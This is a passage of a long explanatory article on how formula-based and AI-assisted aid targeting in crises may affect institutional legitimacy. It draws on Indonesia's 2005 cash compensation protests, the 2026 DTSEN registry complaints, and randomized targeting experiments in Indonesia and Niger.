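# How unequal distribution of AI benefits during crises could undermine institutional legitimacy

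## The claim, its terms and how legitimacy is measured

In an emergency, governments and aid agencies rarely have enough for everyone who needs help. Many now use statistical models to decide who gets it. These include formulas that score households for cash grants, machine-learning systems (programs that find patterns in large datasets) that estimate poverty from phone records, flood forecasts that trigger warnings, and rules that rank hospital staff for a vaccine. One worry is that if these systems favor some groups, the people who lose out may stop trusting the institutions that use them, stop complying with those institutions' decisions, and in the worst case protest in the streets.

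The "AI benefits" at issue are the cash, services, warnings and medical supplies that such a system helps to distribute. The statistical task is often much the same for each. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, points out that officials who divide medical supplies among regions by forecast demand face the same problem as officials who divide cash among households by estimated income, because both have a fixed budget and noisy estimates. Warnings differ because sending one to one person doesn't leave fewer for others. They reach people unevenly because some people have no phone or live near a river that the forecast doesn't cover.

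The worry bundles together several steps, and any of them could fail:

1. A system distributes aid unevenly.
2. People notice.
3. They judge the result, or the way it came about, to be unfair.
4. They blame an institution, rather than bad luck, their neighbors or a village head.
5. They withdraw their trust in that institution, or stop complying with it.
6. Some of them protest.
7. The institution corrects itself, or comes out weaker.

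No single case tests the whole sequence. An audit can find bias in a model without showing that anybody noticed it, and people may riot at a distribution point even when the list is unbiased. Togo's pandemic cash program, which picked recipients by their phone records, is mostly evidence about the first step. The protests over Indonesia's formula-based compensation payments are evidence about the later steps.

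Crises strain the sequence because there is less to go round, so more people lose out. Officials work in haste and may suspend the home visits and appeals that would catch mistakes in a normal year. Their data are also old. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, note that formulas built on slow-changing traits, such as family makeup and the materials of a house, may miss households that a shock has only just made poor. Crises are also when authorities most need willing cooperation, whether for an evacuation or a quarantine. However, according to *Social movements and collective behavior*, a 2023 review of research in social psychology, looting after disasters is rare and solidarity is the usual response, but the altruistic phase tends to end after a few weeks. A survey taken in the first fortnight may therefore record more patience than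 the institution can count on later.

### Legitimacy and fairness

Legitimacy here means people's belief that an institution has the right to decide, and that they should obey it even when its decision goes against them. This follows the word's use in psychology, where Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is "appropriate, proper, and just", and so to defer to it voluntarily. The condition about adverse decisions matters a good deal for aid, because a family that approves of an agency after receiving its money may only be pleased to have the money.

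The political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thought it a mistake to measure an institution's legitimacy by asking people whether they believe in it. That approach descends from the sociologist Max Weber, whose influence on the subject Beetham called "an almost unqualified disaster". For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and the ruled show their consent through actions such as voting. Power can fail these conditions through a breach of the rules, a gap between the rules and what people believe, or a withdrawal of consent. A researcher judges from public evidence whether power meets them.

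Suppose an agency announces that it will help the poorest first, then uses a formula that ranks people by something other than poverty. On Beetham's account, the agency has already lost some legitimacy, even if nobody has found out, whereas on Tyler's it loses legitimacy only when people change their minds about it. The seven steps follow Tyler because they depend on what people notice and believe, and most of the evidence on aid follows him too. Beetham's account is still a useful check, because applying it means looking at court rulings, published criteria and votes as well as survey answers.

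Distributive fairness, one of two kinds of fairness, concerns who gets what. *Make Me Want to Pay*, a study of tax compliance, defines it as the match between outcomes and an accepted norm. Its example is the equity rule, under which people receive benefits in proportion to what they contribute. In emergency aid, people more often appeal to the norm of need, and they may disagree about who is needy.

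Procedural fairness concerns how an authority reaches its decision. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) draws on interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven factors independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: the effort to be fair, honesty, ethical conduct, the chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to have errors corrected, and the absence of bias. Tyler drew partly on an earlier list by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, which also included consistency, or treating people alike. Four earlier studies of Leventhal's list had found that consistency mattered most. A formula should probably do well on consistency, but it may give people little chance to state their case or have errors corrected unless someone adds a way to do so.

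Researchers on policing generally find that procedural fairness matters more than distributive fairness, but not always. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors*, whose own evidence comes from Guangzhou, cites an earlier Chinese study in which the lawfulness of the police came first, distributive fairness second and procedural fairness third. The two kinds of fairness may also affect different steps of the sequence. *Social Justice and Public Cooperation Intention* cites work linking distributive injustice mainly to political protest, and other work linking procedural justice to compliance and cooperation. Most of this research is about police, courts and taxes, so it is a guess that people react the same way to a list of names on a village notice board.

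Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than one deserves compared with others. The political scientist Ted Gurr's book *Why Men Rebel* (1970) made the concept central to the study of unrest. In *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr (2011) repeats his original definition, a perceived gap between people's "value expectations" and their "value capabilities". Expectations are what people believe is theirs by right, and capabilities are what they believe they can obtain and keep. A disaster lowers capabilities but leaves expectations unchanged. An announcement of aid can raise expectations, so a program that reaches only half a village may create a grievance that hardship alone had not.

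People's sense of deprivation does not always match what they have. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues describe the finding that gave relative deprivation its name in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*. In the Second World War, American air corpsmen were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen, although the airmen were promoted much faster. The proposed explanation was that the airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had just been promoted. A gap that an auditor measures in a model's output is therefore not by itself deprivation in Gurr's sense. Smith and colleagues also stress that protest is associated with feeling that one's group is deprived, rather than with feeling deprived as an individual.

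The link between group deprivation and collective action is modest. *Social movements and collective behavior* gives a correlation of 0.15 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) from the synthesis by Smith and colleagues, and correlations between 0.33 and 0.49 from two other reviews. In all three, anger and resentment predicted action better than merely perceiving a gap. *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation*, which pooled results from 31 countries, found stronger effects in individualistic nations. The effects may therefore be weaker in many of the places that receive emergency aid, which are not especially individualistic.

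Gurr later came to accept that the immediate source of political action is whether and how people are organized, which is another reason why grievance so often leads to no political action. The government's response also matters, since governments that reform seldom become targets of rebellion.

### How researchers measure it

Most studies measure legitimacy with surveys. The simplest ask whether people trust an institution or are satisfied with it, but a better question for legitimacy is whether they accept its right to decide. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) used the 2005 round of Afrobarometer, which surveyed more than 23,000 people in 18 African countries. Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department "always has the right to make people pay taxes", and they rated similar statements about the courts and the police.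 The average respondent had a predicted 74% chance of accepting the tax department's authority, compared with 78% for the courts and 82% for the police.

The study then estimated how much that chance changed between the least and the most favorable view of the government, other things equal. Seeing officials as honest and able to enforce the law raised it by about 17 percentage points on average. Believing that the government treated citizens, and one's own ethnic group, fairly raised it by about 8, and never having gone without food in the past year raised it by only 2. This order is suggestive for aid because perceived competence and fair treatment affected acceptance more than material security did. But going without food is a crude measure of what a government has delivered, and the item about one's ethnic group, which the study classes as procedural, could just as well measure who gets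 what. A survey taken once also can't show which belief came first.

Levi and colleagues distinguish a stated willingness to obey from actual compliance, on which they had no data. Compliance can be a misleading measure of legitimacy, because people obey out of fear or habit as well as conviction. *Social distancing in America*, a study of behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, therefore measured a normative obligation to obey the authorities separately from a non-normative one.

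Votes are stronger evidence because they have consequences, and Beetham counts them as expressions of consent. But he concedes that people may consent out of self-interest. A vote also records support for the current government, which is different from accepting a ministry's right to draw up the list.

Protest is the most visible measure and perhaps the easiest to misread. Surveys often ask whether people have signed a petition, joined a demonstration or occupied a building, or would be willing to, but saying so takes little effort. Event counts depend on which events the researcher includes. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites a study in which, of 2,809 protests between 2006 and 2020, 61% involved marches or demonstrations and 15% involved violence, so a count of riots would miss most of them. Protest counts also can't distinguish people who are content from people who think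 a system is unfair but have no organization.

### The arithmetic of targeting errors

Targeting means choosing which people or places receive aid when there is not enough for all. Its exclusion error is the share of eligible people who do not receive aid. Its inclusion error is aid that goes to ineligible people, which researchers measure as either the share of recipients who are ineligible or the share of ineligible people who receive aid.

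If an agency randomly assigns 200 grants among 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, about 40 grants reach poor households and 160 go to others, so 80% of recipients are included by mistake. If 400 of the households are poor, the same method reaches about 80 poor households and the error falls to 60% of recipients, although the method has not improved. Premand and Schnitzer, who use these percentages, complain that comparisons between programs often overlook this effect of the poverty rate.

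| 1,000 households, 200 grants | Poor households paid | Inclusion error (share of recipients) | Inclusion error (share of ineligible) | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 poor, random draw | 40 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 400 poor, random draw | 80 | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 400 poor, perfect selection | 200 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The last row matters most politically. If a share *p* of households is poor and there is money for only a smaller share *c*, even a perfect selection method leaves out 1 − *c*/*p* of the poor, which here is half of them. After their experiment in Niger, Premand and Schnitzer concluded that the differences between selection methods were small compared with the exclusion caused by limited funding. A family that receives no aid cannot easily tell whether the formula or the budget excluded it, and may blame either.

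Errors also depend on what an agency does with its estimates. Agencies usually treat each prediction as exact, which concentrates money on households whose predicted poverty is partly noise. Yamin used survey data from nine African countries to simulate a payment rule that allows for uncertainty in the predictions. With the same predictions and budget, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule.

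### Three ways of choosing recipients

A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits. Analysts measure consumption in detail for a sample of households and record traits an interviewer can check quickly, such as housing quality, schooling, assets and family size. A statistical regression gives each trait a weight. Interviewers then record only these traits for everyone else, and the agency pays households whose weighted score falls below a cutoff. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). The tests are imprecise. Yamin cites earlier work in nine African countries in which a basic version missed, on average, about 72% of the poor.

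Community-based targeting lets local residents or committees choose who receives aid, typically by ranking households from poorest to richest. They can take into account things no formula records, such as last month's illness or lost harvest. But they may show favoritism, know too little about distant neighbors, or tire as the ranking goes on. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgment in aid allocation, describes the method as trading accuracy for legitimacy. Field experiments in Indonesia and Niger found different results on whether it increases legitimacy.

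Phone-based targeting replaces the household interview with records that mobile operators already hold. Researchers survey a sample of subscribers to learn how poor they are, then train a machine-learning model to predict poverty from phone use. The model then estimates the poverty of every other subscriber, in days rather than months. This misses people without phones unless someone finds them another way. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that in Afghanistan such a model scored 0.68 at identifying ultra-poor households, on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An asset-based method scored 0.73, and phone and survey data combined scored 0.78. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares all three methods and finds proxy means tests the most accurate. It finds phone-based targeting more cost-effective when the budget is small relative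 to the number of households to screen, and estimates that it would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programs.

### What older formulas can show about AI

Most of the evidence on how the public reacts to allocation by algorithm comes from proxy means tests, because far more people have lived under them than under machine-learning systems. The two are reasonably comparable because both predict need from indirect signs, rank people and set a cutoff, which leaves near-identical neighbors on opposite sides. Newer technology has not eliminated the errors. By Yamin's reading of the literature, more flexible machine-learning methods often improve targeting only modestly.

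The analogy is weakest on opacity. A woman rejected under a proxy means test can at least point out that the interviewer recorded a tin roof when hers is thatch. She can't point to a similar error when a model weighs hundreds of features of her calling habits, and the official handling her case may not be able to either. The difference is only one of degree, because agencies often keep the weights in a proxy means test secret to stop people gaming it.

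AI models also differ in scale, especially from committees. A biased committee wrongs one village, but a single model applied everywhere repeats the same mistake for everyone who shares a trait, such as a language, a region or a cheap phone plan, and so can disadvantage a whole group. If Smith and colleagues are right that protest goes with group deprivation, such errors carry more political risk than the same number scattered at random, provided the people affected can see the pattern.

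## Indonesia: compensation allocated by formula and the protests that followed

In 2005, Indonesia used a formula called a proxy means test to decide which households would get cash after a jump in fuel prices. Protests followed in many villages, and two economists later linked errors in the list of recipients to crime. The case is about as close as the evidence comes to showing the full sequence from uneven distribution to protest, though the formula was only one of several things that went wrong.

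### A list drawn up in three months

In October 2005 the government cut its fuel subsidies. The price of gasoline nearly doubled, and the price of kerosene, which poor households used for cooking, nearly tripled. To offset the increases, the government created Bantuan Langsung Tunai ("direct cash assistance", or BLT), which paid households 100,000 rupiah a month, then about $10. Within about three months it had selected some 18.6 million households, roughly a third of the country's total.

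Statistics Indonesia (BPS), the national statistics agency, selected the recipients, starting from lists of poor households that village heads supplied. Interviewers then had to visit those households and record 14 indicators, such as floor area, wall material, type of toilet, cooking fuel and the schooling of the household head. BPS combined the answers into a score, using separate weights for each district because a dirt floor may indicate poverty in one district and be ordinary in another. Households on the poor side of a centrally set cut-off got the money.

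Village heads and interviewers exercised a good deal of discretion before the formula was applied. A household that the village head left off the list might never get a score. Some interviewers skipped questions, which left the formula with incomplete data. And because the central government set the cut-off, a village head whose neighbors complained could not change it. BLT is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a well-run formula. It is better evidence about what happens when a government applies a formula in a hurry to poor data, as in many emergencies.

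### Errors, protests and crime

Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*, compared the households that received BLT with those that were eligible, then examined whether communities with more targeting errors fared worse. They found that 43% of recipients were above the eligibility cut-off (the inclusion error) and 46.5% of eligible households received nothing (the exclusion error).

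These percentages imply that about 8 million of the 18.6 million recipient households did not qualify, and that about 9 million households qualified but received nothing. About 20 million households would then have been eligible, so the program had nearly enough grants for all of them, and a perfect list would have left out only about 6% of those eligible. Most of the exclusion in Indonesia therefore came from the selection, whereas Premand and Schnitzer attribute most of the exclusion in Niger to limited funding. The calculation is rough, and some of the apparent errors may not be errors, because a household can be poor when the interviewer calls and better off by a later survey.

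Cameron and Shah report protests over the program in 35% of 566 surveyed villages, or about 200. That rate is high, given that most research finds feelings of deprivation only weakly predict collective action. But it is a share of villages rather than people, and a protest could be anything from a few angry residents at the village office to a large crowd. In a 2009 review of the program, the economist Muliadi Widjaja described village officials who refused to take part because they feared protests.

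The study also links mistargeting to a 5.8% rise in crime and to lower participation in community groups. Neither outcome measures legitimacy, because a theft usually hurts a neighbor, and a villager who stops going to group meetings may still accept the government's right to draw up the list. If mistargeting did cause these changes, villagers directed part of their resentment at each other rather than at an institution.

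Aid to ineligible households mattered more for these outcomes than the failure to reach eligible ones. Relative deprivation explains this better than hardship does, because if hardship drove people to steal or withdraw, missing eligible households should have mattered more. A poor family that gets nothing in a village where hardly anyone gets anything can blame a small budget. If a better-off neighbor receives 300,000 rupiah every three months, the family can compare itself with that neighbor and has what looks like proof that the list is wrong. The payment can also annoy people who were never eligible but are no richer than the neighbor.

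Many aid agencies would rather pay some people who don't need help than miss people who do, and they usually do this by loosening the eligibility cut-off. But Cameron and Shah's finding suggests that the extra payments may do social harm in places where people know each other's circumstances. The finding probably doesn't count against paying everybody, since a universal grant has no list of chosen recipients for others to resent.

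Inclusion error measured as a share of recipients tends to be higher where fewer households are poor, so richer communities may look more mistargeted even if their officials were equally careful. Comparisons between communities therefore have to hold poverty constant.

### Did the errors cause the trouble?

The published article says that mistargeting had "significant negative social consequences", whereas the 2012 working paper used less causal wording. The working paper's wording fits the evidence better, because the targeting errors were not randomly assigned. They were more common in some communities than others, for reasons that may also have affected crime.

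Village government is the most obvious of these. A lazy or corrupt village head could produce a bad list and also do little about theft, so crime and mistargeting would rise together even if neither affected the other. The price shock is another, because families who depended on kerosene or diesel lost more than others, and a community with many such families may have had more crime regardless of who received the cash. Statistical controls help with differences that surveys record, such as poverty, but surveys rarely record how competent a village head is. Protests could also have caused mistargeting, if officials added ineligible households to quiet people who were already protesting.

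The protests are easier to connect to the program than the crime is, because people were protesting about the program itself. But a more accurate list would not necessarily have prevented them. Cameron and Shah point to Progresa, the cash program that Mexico began in 1997, which had comparable targeting errors but caused no known unrest. This suggests that targeting errors alone are not enough to cause protests.

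Progresa differed from BLT in several ways that could account for this. It expanded over years. Its staff surveyed all the households in the poor localities it had selected, so nobody depended on a village head for a place on the list. They then presented the results to a community assembly before payments began. Progresa also paid families on condition that children attended school and went for health checks, which gave recipients a reason to offer neighbors who asked why they were getting money. And it did not coincide with a near doubling of the price of gasoline. Comparing only two countries cannot show which difference mattered most.

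Indonesia's own second round is a somewhat better comparison because the country and the program were the same. In 2008 the government raised fuel prices again, by a little under 30% on average, and revived BLT for seven months. It relied largely on the 2005 list, with limited checks by villages. The list was now three years old and unlikely to be much more accurate than it had been in 2005, but the 2008 round was calmer.

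The first round's trouble may have come from haste and surprise. In 2005 people learned at about the same time that fuel would cost far more, that compensation existed, and that they were or were not on a list whose rules they had never seen. By 2008 they knew what the program was and roughly who would get it. The smaller price rise in 2008 must also have helped. Villages may also have found ways around the list, such as by sharing the money, so that its errors no longer reflected who ended up with the cash.

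In BLT, mistargeting was closely tied to haste, poor communication and the lack of a good way to appeal, which are usually put forward as alternative explanations. Haste made the list worse and left no time to explain or correct it. A family that doesn't know the criteria can't tell a mistake from favoritism, and if it has nowhere to take a complaint, protest may be its only way to ask for a correction. Much of the damage would then be procedural, and a government could repair some of it without a better formula. BLT doesn't show how much, because the program had all of these faults at once. Later experiments in Indonesia and elsewhere varied the selection method, or the information people received, one at a time.

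### Who took the blame

The national government set the formula and the cut-off, but the village head was the official people could reach. The officials in Widjaja's review evidently expected people to direct their anger over BLT at them. These officials had some responsibility because they had supplied the first lists, but villagers could not tell whether the village head, the interviewer or the formula had excluded them.

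*Who gets help and why* (2026), a Devpolicy article by John McCarthy of the Australian National University, describes similar findings from more recent fieldwork on the Family Hope Program, a cash program for about 10 million poor families that also relies on a proxy means test. The researchers asked rural residents to rank their neighbors by wealth and compared the rankings with the official list. In two case studies, the program reached only 44% and 23% of the households that residents considered poor. Village leaders had to accept lists that excluded families their communities thought deserving, and this eroded trust in local government.

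Village heads coped by denying responsibility for the lists, and some leaders informally redistributed the aid to ease tension. This redistribution kept the peace but undid the national program's targeting. Compliance had partly broken down among the officials who were supposed to carry out the decision, which a count of protests would not show. The fieldwork covers only a few communities. Residents' idea of who is poor also differs from the formula's, so the percentages measure disagreement as much as error.

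This pattern is convenient for the national government in the short run, because people get angry at village heads over decisions made elsewhere. The damage falls on local government. The pattern also depends on people believing that the village head has some say, which becomes harder to believe as the system becomes more centralized.

### Complaints about the national registry

In September 2025 Indonesian media reported that 45% of social assistance recipients might be mistargeted. According to Devpolicy, officials then began to check 12 million recipients and removed 1.9 million whom they found ineligible. Waves of protests and complaints followed, especially from people who felt they were victims of system errors or unfounded accusations. The article doesn't give the size of the protests. The episode complicates the lesson of 2005. Removing ineligible households may reduce any resentment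 caused by paying them, but it also creates a grievance among people who had come to rely on the payments, some of whom will have been removed by mistake.

Officials now rank households with a registry called DTSEN, the National Single Socio-Economic Data, which BPS manages. In July 2026 it held records on about 290 million people and 96 million families, according to Jumar's *BPS Sebut Angka Desil Bukan Penghasilan Absolut* (2026). That is nearly the whole population, so a household no longer needs a village head to put it forward. The registry sorts families into deciles, or tenths, with the poorest in decile 1. BPS has no direct measurement of what each family earns or spends. The method is the same as in 2005, but with more data. Metro TV's *BPS Ungkap Penyebab DTSEN Tidak Gunakan Pendapatan dan Perubahan Desil* (2026) explains that the agency uses spending as its stand-in for welfare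 and draws on more than 30 variables.

In September 2026 BPS acknowledged a 23% error rate in the model that estimates household spending (Khalisha, 2026, *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget*). The figure describes the spending estimates and is neither an exclusion error (the share of poor families who miss out) nor an inclusion error. Exactly what it measures is unclear, but it could be the typical gap between estimated and actual spending or the share of families that the model puts in the wrong group.

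The 23% difference is large. If it is typical, a family that spends 1 million rupiah per person a month might appear in the registry at 770,000 or 1.23 million. Neither error matters if a program's cut-off is 500,000. If the cut-off is 900,000, the lower figure wrongly qualifies the family, while the higher one keeps it out. Programs with the same 23% difference could therefore have low or high exclusion errors, depending on how many families spend close to the cut-off.

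Some of the mistakes that upset people were much bigger than that. Yudha (2026), in *Desil Tukang Becak Sempat Berubah Jadi 9, DPR Dorong Pemutakhiran DTSEN*, reported on a pedicab driver whom the registry had for a time placed in decile 9, among the richest fifth of the country. A 23% error in estimated spending would hardly move a poor man that far. A more likely cause is wrong or outdated information about the household, which a better model would not fix.

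Complaints of this kind reached parliament. In early September a parliamentary commission asked BPS to update the decile data within two weeks because mismatches were holding up aid, according to Harian Jogja's *Komisi X Soroti Data Desil, BPS Diminta Tuntaskan 2 Minggu* (2026). Residents can also request an update themselves. But each decile holds a tenth of families, so when one family moves down into the poorest tenth, another has to move up out of it and can lose its aid.

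BPS also had to defend its honesty. CNN Indonesia's *BPS Bersuara soal Tuduhan Manipulasi Desil Demi Turunkan Kemiskinan* (2026) reported the agency's denial that it had set deciles to lower the number of poor people. The accusation doesn't make much sense, because a tenth of families will always be in decile 1, however rich or poor the country becomes. It is still stronger evidence about legitimacy than another complaint about a wrong decile, because the accusers doubted the agency's motives as well as its accuracy. It was also aimed at a national institution rather than a village head. No survey shows how many Indonesians believed it.

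Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, treated the complaints as an opportunity to refine the registry rather than a reason to give up on it. That is reasonable, since the older lists also had serious errors. But the government has also considered using DTSEN to decide who gets subsidies, and a mistake there would affect many families who have never applied for aid. If fuel is among those subsidies, Indonesia could repeat the problems of 2005 with a larger database.

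### The digital system and its use of AI

The government's answer to mistargeting is a digital social protection system, Perlinsos Digital. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares digital aid network for 50 million citizens* (2026) reported that Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan, who chairs the government's digital transformation committee, had promised to include the 50 million poorest citizens. Later that month, Antara News' *RI targets 48 million families for digital social assistance* (2026) reported that the social affairs ministry was targeting about 48 million families, or half the population. The second figure is half of the registry's 96 million families, so the first may confuse families with people. Both figures refer to coverage or registration, not to receiving money.

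Families register themselves or get help from an agent, which matters for people who can't use a smartphone. The system then checks each family's DTSEN decile and records from seven agencies, including vehicle ownership from the traffic police and land certificates from the land agency. Andy Kurniawan, an adviser to the social affairs minister, said the ministry wants to reduce exclusion error. In the past, he said, if one of two equally poor people got nothing, the answer was simply that this person was not in the data.

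Officials describe all this as based on AI, but it involves several different methods. The most concrete use of AI in the minister's account, reported in DNABerita's *Diluncurkan Akhir 2026, Perlinsos Digital Catat 30 Juta Pendaftar* (2026), is face recognition to verify applicants' identities. Looking up whether someone owns a car needs no machine learning. The deciles come from a statistical model of spending, much as in 2005. These descriptions don't include a machine-learning model that decides who is poor, although the system could have one. Complaints about deciles in 2026 are therefore complaints about a proxy means test, not a public reaction to AI.

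The system had not launched by 6 December 2026. Pandjaitan had first said it would launch in the third week of October. CNN Indonesia's *Perlinsos Digital Bakal Meluncur 10 November, Bansos Ditransfer Tunai* (2026) then gave the date as 10 November, and Antara News' *Indonesia finalizes preparations for Digital Social Protection launch* (2026) reported on 8 December that it would launch the next day. On 1 December the communications minister was still visiting a trial in North Sumatra, where registration took about two minutes on average. More than 30 million families or individuals had registered by 7 December, up from 5.7 million at the end of September. Direct payments to bank accounts are due to begin only in 2027.

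On paper, the new system corrects some of BLT's procedural faults. People can check whether they are eligible and submit evidence against a decision, and Lutfiah (2026), in *Digitalisasi Perlinsos, Cara Pemerintah Permudah Pendataran-Penyaluran Bansos*, reports that they can appeal free of charge through a helper. A family can contest a refusal based on a vehicle record more easily than a score built from 30 variables, provided it learns which record counted against it. The refusal can still be wrong, for instance if someone sold a motorcycle years ago and the registration never changed.

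Pandjaitan also expects automation to reduce corruption by reducing contact between people and officials. That may well be right, and it would remove a weakness of the 2005 lists. But automation would also make village heads less responsible for the lists, giving families who think the list is wrong more reason to blame the national government.

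## Niger and Indonesia: formulas, local choice and elite capture

BLT combined lists from village heads with a scoring formula, so the protests don't show whether people objected to the lists or the formula. In late 2008, Indonesia's statistics agency helped a group of economists test formulas and local choice separately. A few years later, researchers working with the government of Niger ran a similar experiment. Both teams randomly assigned selection methods to villages, paid out money and asked residents what they thought. Residents in Indonesia preferred local choice. People in Niger accepted every method, and those who got nothing slightly preferred a formula.

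### The Indonesian experiment

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared methods of selecting households for a cash grant in 640 neighborhoods, which averaged 54 households each. Each selected household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The researchers fixed the number of grants in advance, at about 30% of households overall, so the methods differed only in which households were selected.

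In a third of the neighborhoods, interviewers went door to door and applied a proxy means test, described in an earlier draft by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010). The test used 49 indicators with separate weights for each district, and on average it explained about half of the variation in household consumption. In another third, residents ranked every household at a meeting, and their ranking was final. A facilitator asked them who was better off than whom and placed a card for each household along a string labeled "poorest" at one end and "most well-off" at the other.

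The remaining neighborhoods used a hybrid method. Residents held the same kind of meeting, but the facilitator told them at the start that interviewers would check the households they ranked lowest. The formula then chose the recipients from those households.

The formula was somewhat more accurate than the meetings. The researchers had already measured consumption in a sample of households, and they counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day. The formula misclassified 30% of households, and the meetings misclassified about 33%. The formula missed 52% of poor households and wrongly included 18% of non-poor ones. The meetings raised the share of non-poor households included by almost 5 percentage points, but their effect on the share of poor households missed was too small to distinguish from chance. The formula also did better in Aiken and colleagues' comparison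 of methods.

Most of the additional mistakes involved households near the poverty line, and the meetings identified the very poorest about as well as the formula did. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a program with grants the size of BLT's, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% under the formula and to 32.0% under local choice, so a government that cared only about poverty would have little reason to prefer either.

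Residents, however, liked the meetings much better. In formula neighborhoods, the comment box collected an average of 1.7 complaints and the neighborhood head heard another 4.3. Where residents chose the recipients, the averages were about 0.6 and 1.7. About 94% of neighborhood heads thought the method appropriate under local choice, compared with 57% under the formula. In Central Java, the only province where the researchers surveyed households afterward, 57% of respondents in formula neighborhoods said that a poor household was missing from the list, compared with about 38% where residents had chosen. Facilitators also had trouble handing out the money about half as often where residents had chosen. This may be the most useful result, because it records what people did rather than what they told an interviewer.

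Residents' satisfaction doesn't seem to have depended on taking part in the decision. In about half of the neighborhoods that held meetings, only local leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, could attend. About 18% of households went to these meetings, compared with 48% for the open ones, yet residents were equally satisfied. Alatas and colleagues suggest that knowing the process was local may have been enough, although residents also had fewer disagreements with the names on the list.

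The hybrid makes the first explanation less convincing. Residents under the hybrid also had a local process, but in the household survey they were no happier than people under the plain formula. They did complain less, and their neighborhood heads were more satisfied. The obvious difference from the pure meetings is that the final decision came from the formula. An agency that consults residents and then uses a model to decide may therefore get less credit for the consultation than it expects.

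### The experiment in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer studied 318 villages that were joining a national cash program. The program paid about $20 a month for two years, and the total of about $480 was roughly 160 times the Indonesian grant. Some villages chose recipients with a proxy means test, others with a formula that used the same short questionnaire to predict which households would run short of food, and the rest through local committees.

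Each committee village held an assembly to form three five-person committees: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of men and women who were not leaders. Each committee ranked the village's households separately. The organizers then averaged the three rankings, discarding any score that differed greatly from the other two.

The proxy means test was again the best at finding households with low consumption. About 85% of households in these villages were below the national poverty line. Among the households selected, the share was 93% under the proxy means test, 88% under the food formula and 85% under the committees. By that measure the committees did no better than a lottery, but their choices weren't random. The households they picked had fewer assets, less livestock, lower incomes and smaller food stocks than the ones they passed over.

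The results are less encouraging for emergencies. None of the three methods identified the households that were short of food, at least at harvest time, when the survey took place. The proxy means test was also somewhat more likely than the committees to miss poor households that had suffered several recent shocks, such as a flood or a death in the family. The difference was about 5 percentage points for a typical increase in the number of shocks. Critics of formulas would expect a difference in this direction, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

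Three to five months after payments began, the researchers interviewed both recipients and non-recipients. About 89% were satisfied or very satisfied with the method used in their village, and 83% wanted the program to use it again. Average satisfaction hardly differed between methods. It differed a good deal between people who got money and people who didn't:

| Niger, all methods | Recipients | Non-recipients |
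|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (1 to 4) | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Want the same method used again | 94% | 71% |

The non-recipients' answers are better evidence of legitimacy. About 65% of non-recipients in committee villages wanted the same method again, compared with about 7 percentage points more under the proxy means test and 11 points more under the food formula. Yet non-recipients in proxy-means-test villages were about 12 points more likely than those in committee villages to say that the program had paid someone who wasn't poor. They apparently thought the formula's list contained more mistakes and still preferred the formula, which is a fairly clear example of people judging a procedure separately from its outcome.

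The survey probably overstates approval. Before payments started, each village held a meeting to check its list, and residents approved more than 99% of the names. Premand and Schnitzer report that people tend to avoid disagreeing with a list once officials have presented it, and the same reluctance may have affected survey answers. It should affect all three methods about equally, though, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 71% figure. Villagers' reports of local tension also did not differ by method.

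### Why the two countries differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Indonesia | Niger |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | About $3, once | About $20 a month for two years |
| Households paid | 30% | 43% |
| Households below the poverty line used | About a third | 85% |
| Who chose locally | One meeting, open or for leaders only | Three committees of five |

One explanation is that the formula clashed with local ideas of poverty in Indonesia but not in Niger. Indonesian residents gave weight to a household's ability to earn, so they considered widows poorer than their consumption suggested, and the meetings reflected this while the formula did not. In Niger, researchers asked households to rank each other, and 62% of the committees' choices and 59% of the proxy means test's choices fell among the poorest 43% in these rankings. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable,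 so by villagers' own standards the formula chose about as well as the committees.

Trust in the people choosing also differed. In Niger, 48% of respondents thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, and 37% believed it very strongly. Those who suspected this were less likely to want committees again. They had some grounds for suspicion, because in the mixed committee's rankings, members' households were 20 percentage points more likely to qualify than other equally poor households. The advantage was 14 points in the leaders' rankings and close to zero in the women's.

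Averaging the three rankings reduced the advantage to about 8 points. It also corrected each committee's tendency to overlook poor households that few neighbors knew. Committee members made up about 12% of households in a typical village, so an 8-point advantage amounts to roughly 1% of households, or a little over 2% of the grants. Members' relatives gained nothing measurable. The loss to self-dealing was therefore small, much smaller than the level of suspicion might suggest.

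The pattern was the opposite in Indonesia, where Alatas and colleagues tested for elite capture, the diversion of aid to local leaders, their relatives or their supporters. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get a grant where residents chose recipients at meetings than where the formula chose them, regardless of income. Limiting the meetings to leaders didn't increase errors either.

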